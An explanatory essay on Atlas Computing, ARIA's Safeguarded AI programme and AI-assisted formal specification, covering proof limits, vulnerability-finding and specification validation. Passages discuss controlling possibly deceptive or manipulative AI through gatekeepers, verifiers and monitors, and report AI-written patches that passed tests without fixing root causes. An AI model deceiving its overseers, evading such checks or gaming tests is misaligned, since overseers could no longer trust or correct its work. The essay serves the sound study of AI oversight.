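# Atlas Computing and other nonprofit work on AI-assisted formal specification

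## Atlas Computing's founding argument for formal specification

Atlas Computing is a small US nonprofit that works on AI-assisted formal specification. A formal specification defines, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must and must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification for every input the specification covers. Engineers have done this for a few operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, usually at great expense. Evan Miyazono, an applied physicist by training, founded Atlas in October 2023 because he believed that AI could reduce the expense, and that the same technique could then help control AI. People would state exactly what requirements an AI's output must meet, and a machine would check that the output meets them.

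The plan depends on whether AI can help write specifications that express what people mean, and on how much safer a system is when it has been proven to meet them.

### Specifications, programs and proofs

A program called lean-zip makes a good first example. It is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, and ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks every step of a formal proof. One function in lean-zip compresses data and another decompresses it. A central line of the specification is that, for every string of bytes *d* shorter than a gigabyte,

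decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

The proof is a chain of logical steps from the definitions of the two functions to that equation. A tester could try the functions on a billion strings, but the equation covers every string under the limit, of which there are more than 256 to the power of a billion.

It covers nothing else, though. A "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the same equation, so lean-zip needs further proofs about the compression format. A proof establishes only that the program meets the specification as written, given whatever the proof assumes.

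kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment that showed both limits. A programmer had Anthropic's AI model Claude attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with malformed inputs until something breaks. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs outside it. A 156-byte ZIP file labeled as holding exabytes of data could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. The other bug was a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it) in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that Lean's proofs assume works.

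All verified software has a layer like this. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Their *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions: the hardware behaves as advertised, and some 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Their proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so an attacker may still learn something by measuring how long operations take.

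The specification can also be wrong. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an incorrect rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a formally verified cryptography library. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's maker, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard. Checking that a specification matches its authors' intent is called specification validation, and a proof about the code cannot replace it.

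The proof checker is probably the smallest concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean had two ways of evaluating a function that cuts up strings, and they disagreed on one absurd input. That disagreement yields a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. But the flaw lay outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The trick also needed an option that extends trust to Lean's compiler, and Lean's list of a proof's axioms shows whether the proof uses that option. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

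### The organisation and its workflow

Before Atlas, Miyazono ran a research grants programme and a team that studied how science works, both at Protocol Labs, the company that created the file-sharing system IPFS. When Atlas Computing announced itself on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, it had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. It had no office, and its only staff were Miyazono, the chief executive, and Daniel Windham, the software lead. In February that year, Miyazono (2024) had told supporters in *Atlas Computing updates* that the work so far was mostly fundraising, planning, writing and building a network. Atlas planned to build tools and a community around Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme with a similar design, but took no money from the programme.

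In the workflow described in the announcement, a person, group or institution writes a specification of baseline safety requirements for some AI output, then questions that specification using tools that contain no machine learning. A separate AI system generates candidate solutions from the specification, each with evidence that it complies. An automatic tool, also without machine learning, checks the evidence. Today, by contrast, people at best read the candidates themselves.

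The arrangement is designed so that nobody has to trust the AI that generates the candidates. Even if the AI is mistaken or deceptive, a bad candidate will still fail the check. People must instead trust the checker and the specification, so the safeguard doesn't cover anything the specification omits.

Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page paper for policymakers, names four kinds of tool that the workflow needs:

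- tools that generate specifications from natural language
- tools that help people understand, compare and improve specifications and find their edge cases
- tools that write programs from specifications with little or no human input
- tools that supply proofs, or other objective evidence, that the programs comply

Atlas presented all this as an addition to existing safety methods. One of these is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model against a written list of principles. Atlas compared the people who write the principles to legislators whose laws are so nuanced that only a language model can apply them, acting as both executive and judge. A formal specification would add a minimum set of objective rules that a non-learned system enforces. Atlas also called its approach a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work exceeds people's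 ability to check it. Both comparisons seem fair but limited. A mechanical judge cannot be persuaded to ignore a rule, but it can only apply rules that somebody has managed to state exactly, and many of the things people want from an AI ("be kind", "don't mislead") are not rules of that kind.

In its early documents, Atlas makes five claims to justify funding this work over other kinds of safety work: that AI makes attacks cheaper and insecure code more common; that proof favours defenders; that proof is rare because it is expensive, and AI can cut the cost; that people can review specifications but could never keep up with reviewing outputs; and that good products of this sort would draw research away from riskier general AI.

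### Cheaper attacks, worse code

Atlas feared that AI models would become able to patch flaws and exploit them at about the same time, which favours attackers because patches take time to reach users. Models have since become very good at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, their scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Evidence of actual attacks is less clear. Galois, a company that sells formal methods, cites an attempted intrusion into the water infrastructure of Monterrey, Mexico, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. The attackers used Claude and GPT models. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found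 that attackers had exploited only two. However, defenders found and reported those flaws, so the count gives little idea of what attackers are finding for themselves.

Atlas based its concern about insecure code on a 2022 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. Assistants have improved greatly since, and Atlas said only that the trend might not reverse. The best recent evidence concerns repairs rather than new code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing what the program did. Many blocked only some of the routes, or passed the tests without fixing the root cause. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but the unreliable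 repairs do support Atlas's concern.

### Whether proof favours the defender

A proof can exclude a whole class of bugs without anyone having to find them individually. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* gives the example of buffer overflows, which the kernel doesn't have if it behaves exactly as specified and the assumptions hold. The fuzzing of lean-zip supports this for AI-written code.

The value of this advantage depends on how well the alternative works, which is to find bugs with AI and then fix them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the biggest public trial of that approach. It gives selected organisations access to the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity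 of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings. Its public ledger showed 4,866 reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, and 217 fixed, or about 0.6% of the total. According to VulnCheck, the total grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

Those numbers overstate the problem. The ledger lags behind events. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its own dashboard when the ledger listed 202. Outsiders can also see only the open-source part, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear in the ledger. Organisations with paid staff seem to cope far better. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to find and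 fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, and Anthropic says that one release from Palo Alto Networks carried more than five times the usual number of patches. So flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but mostly where a few overworked maintainers have to do the fixing.

AISLE, a security company, is a more awkward case for Atlas. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, the company's own account, Fort reports that its AI system found 20 unknown flaws in OpenSSL, the cryptographic library behind much of the internet, across three security releases from September 2025 to April 2026. They included all twelve in the January release. OpenSSL's maintainers also accepted fixes that the system had written for ten of them. None of this seems to have involved formal proof. If AI can clean up one of the world's most heavily audited codebases this way, it is less clear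 why formal specifications are needed.

Part of the answer is in the same account. Three of the January bugs had survived since 1998–2000 despite all that auditing, and each new release brought more, so nobody knows how many remain. AISLE reported one flaw on 6 January 2026, Anthropic found it independently on 10 March, and the patch came out on 7 April. An attacker with similar tools could also have found it in those three months. In principle, a proof would have prevented that exposure, but the flaw was in hand-written assembly, which seL4's proofs assume to be correct. Other research groups have verified such code.

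Atlas's claim therefore holds for components that somebody has specified and proved correct. Most existing software has no specification to check it against, and for that software the only practical option in 2026 is AI-assisted patching.

### Cost

Atlas Computing put the cost of verified code in one project at roughly twice that of a comparable unverified system. The ratio for the seL4 kernel is somewhat higher. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post by the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, puts seL4 at just under $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools, and a similar unverified kernel at a half to a third of that. Heiser's later talk, *Security is no excuse for poor performance!* (2022), puts the unverified kernel at $100–150 a line, which makes the ratio closer to three or four, and a conventionally certified commercial kernel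 at $1,000 a line. Even before AI, then, verified code cost more than ordinary code but much less than code certified to a high standard by conventional means.

Money may also be the wrong measure, because few people can do this work. The seL4 kernel, at around 8,700 lines, took about 25 person-years, though Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, thought a repeat would need fewer than ten. When Miyazono consulted supporters of the idea at US agencies and Amazon's cloud business in early 2024, they described a shortage of talent as the main limit.

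AI has reduced both. Lean (2026) describes lean-zip as the work of a general-purpose AI that autonomously converted the C library, passed its test suite and proved the result correct. Atlas has turned out most clearly right on this claim, and sooner than most people expected in 2024. But easier proof did not help with lean-zip's archive reader, because nobody had specified how it should behave.

### Reviewing specifications instead of outputs

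Miyazono expected human reviewers to fall behind as AI improved, and Glasswing suggests he was right. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It then began offering unreviewed reports to maintainers willing to sort through them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports, confirmed six as minor, and still had nine open.

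Specifications may be easier to review than code because they can be much shorter than the programs they govern. The compression equation, for example, fits on one line. Specifications can also be reused. Atlas Computing pictured a system in which AI regenerates the software from the same specification whenever an underlying component changes, so one careful review would serve for many versions of the code.

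But a specification needs expert readers, and experts make mistakes. Verification of seL4 uncovered 460 bugs by Heiser's count, of which 150 were in the specification and 160 in the C code. Attempting a proof is evidently a good way to expose a muddled specification, and Atlas's tools could exploit that. A proof attempt cannot expose a requirement that nobody thought of, though, and seL4's developers acknowledge that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover. So Atlas was right about the bottleneck, but moving it from outputs to specifications helps only if people can judge specifications well, and in 2024 the tools for that barely existed. In *Formally scalable AI oversight through specifications*, Miyazono listed a good interface for developing specifications as something he would love to see.

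### Drawing research away from general AI

The last claim makes this a plan for AI safety as well as for better software. Miyazono reasoned that AI could have quantitative safety guarantees in limited domains, as other kinds of engineering do. If Atlas showed that products with such guarantees were easy and rewarding to build, research effort would shift towards "asymmetrically defensive capabilities rather than risky ones". People could then fill in the gaps between the domains instead of trying to solve alignment all at once.

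Atlas planned to apply specification to toxicology as well as software. It wanted to run a competition in predicting whether chemicals are toxic, modeled on CASP, the long-running contest in predicting protein structures. A list of measurable biological effects would serve as the specification language. The competition was a good way to test whether specification works outside software. No proof assistant can check what a molecule does in a liver, so the most anyone can offer is a well-calibrated prediction. By February 2024 Miyazono had made the project a lower priority, though the year's goals included finding funding and a leader for it.

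Events have mostly gone against Atlas's main point. Its paper called for research to shift from ever more capable language models to architectures that produce verified outputs. But a general-purpose AI wrote and proved lean-zip, and Galois hopes the mathematical ability of the same frontier models will make verification cheap. Verification has become easier because general AI has improved, so this progress is no reason to stop improving general AI.

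Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security and has wanted this line of work to succeed for years, raises a different objection. Venture capitalists have invested heavily in formal methods, especially Lean, but he argues that this investment does not improve AI security by default. He expects most of the start-ups now proving mathematical theorems to move on to selling quality assurance for software. A bank that buys verified payment code gets better code, but the AI that wrote it is no more constrained than before. Someone would have to deliberately apply the tools to AI security problems, and Dougherty advises assuming that nobody will.

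## Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Some researchers aimed from the start to use formal verification to control AI. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI (GSAI), after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that David Dalrymple and co-authors released in May 2024. Dalrymple, known online as davidad, was then running a programme on the same idea at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Atlas came from the same circle of researchers but chose an easier version of the problem.

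### The guarantee

GSAI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check for themselves. The resulting guarantee has the form

P(*S* violates *φ*) ≤ *ε*, according to world model *M*

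This means that, in this model, system *S* violates specification *φ* with probability at most *ε*. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the approach by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of at most a 1% chance that some subsystem exceeds 15°C during operation.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for something like a power grid, so the world model can be a set of probability distributions, and the bound must hold for every one of them. If the real grid behaves like any member of the set, the real risk is also at most *ε*. A model that may be vague but isn't wrong is called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without being exact. Including more possibilities in the set makes a useful bound harder to prove and leads the verifier to reject more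 actions that are actually harmless.

Proving the bound does not require simulating every possible future. Suppose someone finds a function *V* that gives every state of the system a number, never negative, such that:

- *V* is at most *ε* in the starting state
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- from any state, the expected value of *V* one step later is no higher than its value now

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most *ε*. If we stop the clock when the system becomes unsafe, *V* is at least 1 at that point. So if this happened with probability greater than *ε*, the average of *V* would have risen above *ε*, which the third condition rules out. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI can search for one, as in Atlas's workflow.

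The position paper grades world models, specifications and verifiers by their rigour. The weaker world models are black-box simulators that learn from data. Human experts have audited every part of the stronger ones, and the strongest come with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics. Specifications could in principle cover everything people want, but Ammann has the much narrower aim of listing the states that a particular system must not enter. Verifiers range from ordinary testing, through estimates that would converge on a correct bound given unlimited computing time, to proofs of the bound itself.

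### Why ordinary software is easier

For proofs about ordinary software, most of the world model already exists in the programming language's semantics, the rules that fix what each instruction does. The lean-zip equation is only about inputs and outputs, so proving it required no model of the weather or electricity demand, and *ε* is zero.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, makes the same distinction. A specification of a system's inputs and outputs is enough for some useful properties, but physical safety also needs a model of the environment where the system operates. Atlas's plan for software is therefore narrower than GSAI and much easier, though its toxicology competition would have needed such a model. Software verification still relies on a small world model, made up of assumptions about hardware, compilers and runtimes. The buffer overflow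 in Lean's runtime was a case where one of these assumptions was false.

### ARIA's first plan

ARIA funded Dalrymple's attempt through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is backed by £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. He began his case for the programme with the weakness of testing. Evaluators can ask a model only a finite set of questions. A bad answer reveals a problem, but good answers are little evidence of how the model would handle other questions. Users can also build the model into larger programs that no evaluator tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family of starting conditions.

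He proposed a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's actions through only after verifying them against a safety specification. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day, would help experts write the world model and specification, which people would then audit. Other models adapted from them would search for proofs. A third process would turn a powerful model into a neural network simple enough to verify, and this network would carry out tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme never depended on proving properties of the billions of numbers inside a frontier model, which Ammann agrees is hopeless.

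Dalrymple organised the funding around three objections from sceptics: nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, an AI that provably met such a specification would be uncompetitive, and nobody would use it anyway. Each objection had its own technical area, with tools for the first, machine learning for the second and applications for the third.

Dalrymple also had a political aim. If scientists around the world agreed that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible, the countries and companies competing over AI might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until the danger had passed. He modeled their choice as a game. He estimated that people thought this approach would take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI in the meantime, and under those beliefs nobody would want to wait. He thought a successful programme could convince them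 that it would take 13 years and yield 6%, which would make waiting rational for each player as long as the others also waited. He was relying on a demonstration in one or two industries to change beliefs by that much, though the numbers are rough guesses in a simplified model.

### The pivot

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the programme's machine-learning area. According to its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), applications were due by 1 October 2025 and the winner would work from early 2026 until the end of 2027. ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been better than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive without ARIA, and that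 he would probably have picked no winner. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once.

This looks like a good decision, because a general-purpose AI later wrote lean-zip and proved it correct without a specialised training programme from ARIA. But lean-zip is ordinary software, so it is weaker evidence that general AI will soon be good at modelling power grids.

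Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, is now its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026, she gives two reasons for the pivot. The first is the pace of AI progress. The second, which Dalrymple's interview had not mentioned, is that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to improve "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tools, which is a large addition. Before the pivot, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing had advertised £14.2 million for the programme's software infrastructure and human interfaces together.

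The pivot also changed the purpose of the proofs, which in 2024 was to constrain a powerful AI. In the first applications planned under the 2026 thesis, AI agents write software with proofs attached, and the proofs protect the systems that run on it from human and AI attackers. Dougherty's complaint that verified payment code leaves the AI itself unconstrained therefore applies to ARIA too, although a water system that resists either kind of attacker is still worth having.

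Ammann wants tools that make AI agents useful without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she acknowledges that how much the agents help will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

#### Specifications become the thing to trust

Ammann wants a new database for formal work that lets thousands of proofs be developed in parallel and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. As AI agents take over the proving, people will have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. One strand of the programme therefore studies how people can work on these with AI. It includes elicitation, which means drawing out the requirements a specification should state, even when people's knowledge is tacit or each person holds only part of it. It also includes auditing, where software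 would search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to a human reviewer.

A separate strand, for social scientists, concerns whose requirements should count. An engineer can specify exactly what a dam controller must do, but how much flood risk the valley should accept isn't an engineering question. Ammann wants methods that help groups with different attitudes to risk deliberate and bargain over a specification. Atlas's early documents described "a person, group or institution" writing the safety requirements, with much less about what happens when the group disagrees.

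#### Cybersecurity first

The first applications are in cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attacks easier and partly because verification has worked there before. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter built to carry a crew. Dalrymple's favourite demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

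In May 2026 ARIA opened a call for proposals on this work, listed at £20 million on its *Funding opportunities* page. The aim is to find the most ambitious security-critical systems that AI and formal methods can verify today. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, each "blue team" will receive £2.5–3.5 million to build verified systems, and a "red team" will receive £2–3 million to try to break into them. The £20 million would pay for the red team and perhaps five to seven blue teams. Including a red team is a very good idea, because attackers can exploit any assumption in a proof that doesn't hold in practice, and the red team's successes would show which assumptions those are.

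The first round closed on 1 July. ARIA then switched to rolling applications in quarterly batches, with a cut-off on 31 October. ARIA warns on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it expects to support only a few projects this way and may make no awards in a given cycle.

### Atlas's relation to the programme

Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked together at Protocol Labs. Atlas took no ARIA money. In 2024 it described its role as prototyping, user experience and adoption. In April 2025 Miyazono reported that Atlas had just organised a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit for about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy, and was likely to hold another in about six months.

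ARIA's aims in 2026 look a lot like Atlas's in 2024. Both organizations start with software security, expect general AI to do most of the proving, and think people need dedicated tools for writing and checking specifications. Atlas asked for software that helps people find the edge cases in a specification, and Ammann now asks for nearly the same thing.

Ammann knew Atlas's work. In her 2025 defence of GSAI, she thanked Miyazono for comments on a draft and pointed to Atlas's research agenda when describing how AI could infer specifications from old code. But neither ARIA nor Atlas attributes the new direction to Atlas, and it could have other explanations. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis already included interfaces for experts writing specifications, and anyone who saw AI getting better at proofs could have decided to start with software. ARIA also still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices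 and climate models, well beyond what Atlas planned for its software tools.

### Whether the model matches the world

The main objection to GSAI is that a proof about a model guarantees little about the real system if the model leaves out something important. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally verified part of the lander's computer system, but their proof covered design errors, not the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only around 20% of the failure risk to software.

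Dickson adds that proofs of safety for drones or DNA synthesis machines would be worth a fortune, so somebody would already be selling them if they were at all practical. This is a fair reason for doubt, but a weaker one than in 2024 because the cost of proofs has fallen so much. Some of Dickson's criticism was also directed at bolder claims than Ammann's. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had written that provably safe systems could counteract every risk listed in a well-known survey of AI catastrophes, whereas Ammann says outright that GSAI doesn't promise complete safety.

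Ammann's main reply to Dickson is the sound overapproximation, and their most useful disagreement is about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Ammann answers that the prediction is unnecessary. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a cell by pairing with any protein on the surface of human cells. The test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, a tradeoff she accepts, and she admits that it is beyond current capabilities.

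The example shows how an overapproximation can avoid an impossible calculation, but also how it can fail. Dickson had mentioned another route to harm, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A model of how viruses enter cells would miss this route, so it could be sound about infection without being sound about harm.

Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the system while it runs. A monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions, and if they diverge, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The proof then only needs to show that this backup could still rescue the system over the next couple of steps, not that the main controller will be safe for years. One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, replied that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but this seems to overlook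 that the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which is what the monitor checks. Monitoring works only where trouble shows up in the data early enough to act on, which is more plausible for an overheating transformer than for a released virus.

The same critic called it "risible" to expect overapproximations that are both sound and informative. Nobody has settled whether this is possible in general, and the answer probably varies by field. Ammann recommends GSAI for scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic domains, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She would not use it to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. Yet one of the dangers she wants GSAI to contain is an AI able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. Part of her answer is to release only solutions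 that are provably correct and provably unique. The AI could then only give the one right answer or withhold it, which leaves it a single bit with which to influence anyone. Few questions people want to ask a powerful AI have exactly one right answer, so this would exclude most of its uses.

ARIA is now starting with cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest. Critics of GSAI often accept that part of the work. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but denies that it can substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann argues that such software is indirectly relevant to safety because secure infrastructure gives a rogue AI, or a person misusing AI, fewer ways to do damage.

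Dougherty came to a similar view. In July 2024 he had started a newsletter called "Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI", a name Omohundro suggested. He renamed it late in 2025 and gave his reasons in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). He still liked the position paper, but he found it "very scifi" and saw more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. He wanted to connect formal methods to AI security more directly than the GSAI framing allowed. He also thought the word "guarantee" gave the wrong impression. He thinks of formal methods as some of the layers in what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, where several layers of defence, each with holes, together stop most accidents.

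In the same issue, Dougherty distinguished two worries that are often conflated. The first is the gap between the world and the specification, which is Dickson's subject. The second is whether anyone can elicit the right specification from people and check it, which applies to the simplest program as much as to a power grid. Dougherty wrote that someone should "absolutely" be funding an organisation to work on the second, and asked whether anybody was. Atlas had announced that April that it was expanding its work on this problem.

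## Atlas's specification tools and how well AI writes specifications

### The 2024 roadmap

Atlas began its work on specifications with a roadmap of AI tools for formal methods practitioners, which it quietly released in July 2024. It worked on the roadmap with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, using money from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Miyazono saw prototypes as the obvious next step, so Atlas contracted with Topos for Lin and Windham to spend the rest of the year building some. Atlas also hired a product lead to make sure the tools solved real users' problems.

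In a talk on the roadmap, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin made the same case for formal verification that Atlas had made. The roadmap covered specification and then synthesis, which means automatically producing a program from its specification. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, a more recent academic roadmap by Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, starts one step earlier, with eliciting requirements from users.

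Lin also argued that code should be correct by construction instead of generated token by token. A language model writes a program in tokens, or short pieces of text, and nothing in that process rules out mistakes, so someone has to check the result. A correct-by-construction method starts from the specification and turns it into code through steps that preserve its meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system that works this way. AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a small language for describing data formats, and a verified compiler turns the result into C or Rust code. 3DGen has produced parsers, which are programs that read structured data, for 20 network formats.

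For general software, generating code token by token and proving it correct afterwards can also work, as lean-zip showed, if the model produces a good program within a reasonable number of attempts. Either way, someone has to write the specification first.

### The Specification IDE

Programmers usually write, run and debug code in an integrated development environment, or IDE. Atlas wanted to build something similar for specifications. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave it a grant for a tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications for code. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, the tool would help test the accuracy of AI systems that write the code. Miyazono worked on the project with Windham, by then Atlas's chief technology officer. Windham had earlier helped lead the software work on STITCHES, a DARPA project for connecting separate systems. Atlas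 also hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant.

The first domain was natural-language descriptions of cryptography, though Miyazono hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy. Cryptography was a sensible start because published standards define the algorithms precisely, and almost everyone agrees that implementations should follow them. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* shows how much can be verified against such standards. Microsoft has released specifications, verified code and proofs for SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. AI agents helped write the proofs. But people can still copy a standard incorrectly, as happened with a constant in libcrux's specification.

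Miyazono promised demos and progress reports on Atlas's blog and GitHub page. Atlas does not seem to have released a finished tool or published an evaluation, so there is no evidence about whether the Specification IDE helped anyone write a better specification.

### Why validation is hard

Suppose one bank account holds 100 and another holds 50, and a customer wants to transfer 30 from the first to the second. A first specification might require the total to stay at 150. Every correct transfer satisfies this, but so does a program that does nothing.

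A second attempt requires the sender to lose 30 and the receiver to gain 30. This rules out the idle program, but no program can comply when the sender and receiver are the same account, because a balance of *x* would have to become both *x* − 30 and *x* + 30. Neither version limits who may order the transfer, so a program that let a stranger move the money could satisfy either one.

People can look for such faults in several ways. They can write test cases, which are sample outcomes that the specification should accept or reject. They can use a solver to search for counterexamples, which are either strange outcomes that the specification allows or inputs for which it allows no outcome. They can also try to prove things that should follow from the specification, or have an AI paraphrase it back into English.

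| Check | "The total stays 150" | "The sender loses 30 and the receiver gains 30" | No limit on who may order the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Catch it if one test marks unchanged balances as wrong | Catch it if someone tests a transfer to the same account | Catch it only if someone thinks of a stranger's order |
| Counterexample search | Turns up 100 and 50 as an allowed result | Finds the same-account case unprompted | Misses it |
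| Proofs of consequences | "The sender's balance falls" has no proof | "Every transfer has an allowed result" has no proof | Miss it |
| Paraphrase into English | A reader may notice that no money has to move | Sounds right, so a reader will probably miss it | A reader may notice the omission |

Proofs can also mislead. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could validly prove from the second version that the total never changes, even when an account pays itself, although the specification is impossible to meet. A paraphrase can mislead by filling in something the specification leaves out. An AI that knows how banks work might write "the account holder sends 30", and the reader wouldn't notice that the specification lacks that restriction.

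The missing permission is the hardest fault to find, because a solver can only work with what somebody has written down. Someone has to ask who is allowed to order a transfer. AI may be quite good at this kind of elicitation, since a model trained on text about thousands of payment systems should identify this as a question that usually comes up.

### How well AI writes specifications

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark in this area, tests whether AI models can write programs and prove that they meet given formal specifications. It doesn't test whether models can write the specifications, of which it supplies 12,504. Lin, by then at the Beneficial AI Foundation, was a co-author. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. Off-the-shelf models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean,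 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of each proof automatically. These figures are not fully comparable, because the Lean set included about 4,000 tasks that the others lacked.

The models were given the specifications, so the results bear on Atlas's hope that proofs will become easy to produce. However, Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of the translated specifications by hand and found a handful that were faulty because they had trivial solutions, like the total that stays 150. Some had lost a condition when an AI translated them between languages, and others were already missing something when people wrote them.

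#### Contracts for single functions

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested specification writing directly in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*. Their system, VeriSpecGen, takes an English description of a programming problem and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and outputs). It writes a specification in Lean, consisting of a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input.

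The system first breaks the description into small requirements. If the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, one requirement is that the list isn't empty and another settles what happens in a tie. For each requirement, an AI writes tests, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs that the specification should reject. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification handles each test correctly. When a test fails, the system traces the failure to a requirement and repairs that part of the specification. Once every test passes, the AI writes harder ones to try to break the specification.

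On the specification task in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0% when it wrote specifications directly and 86.6% with VeriSpecGen, which allowed up to 25 rounds of repair. Good feedback evidently matters more than extra attempts, since the model reached only 72.2% when it judged and revised its own work for as many rounds. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose from 29.3% to 50.3% with VeriSpecGen but fell to 27.0% when it judged its own work.

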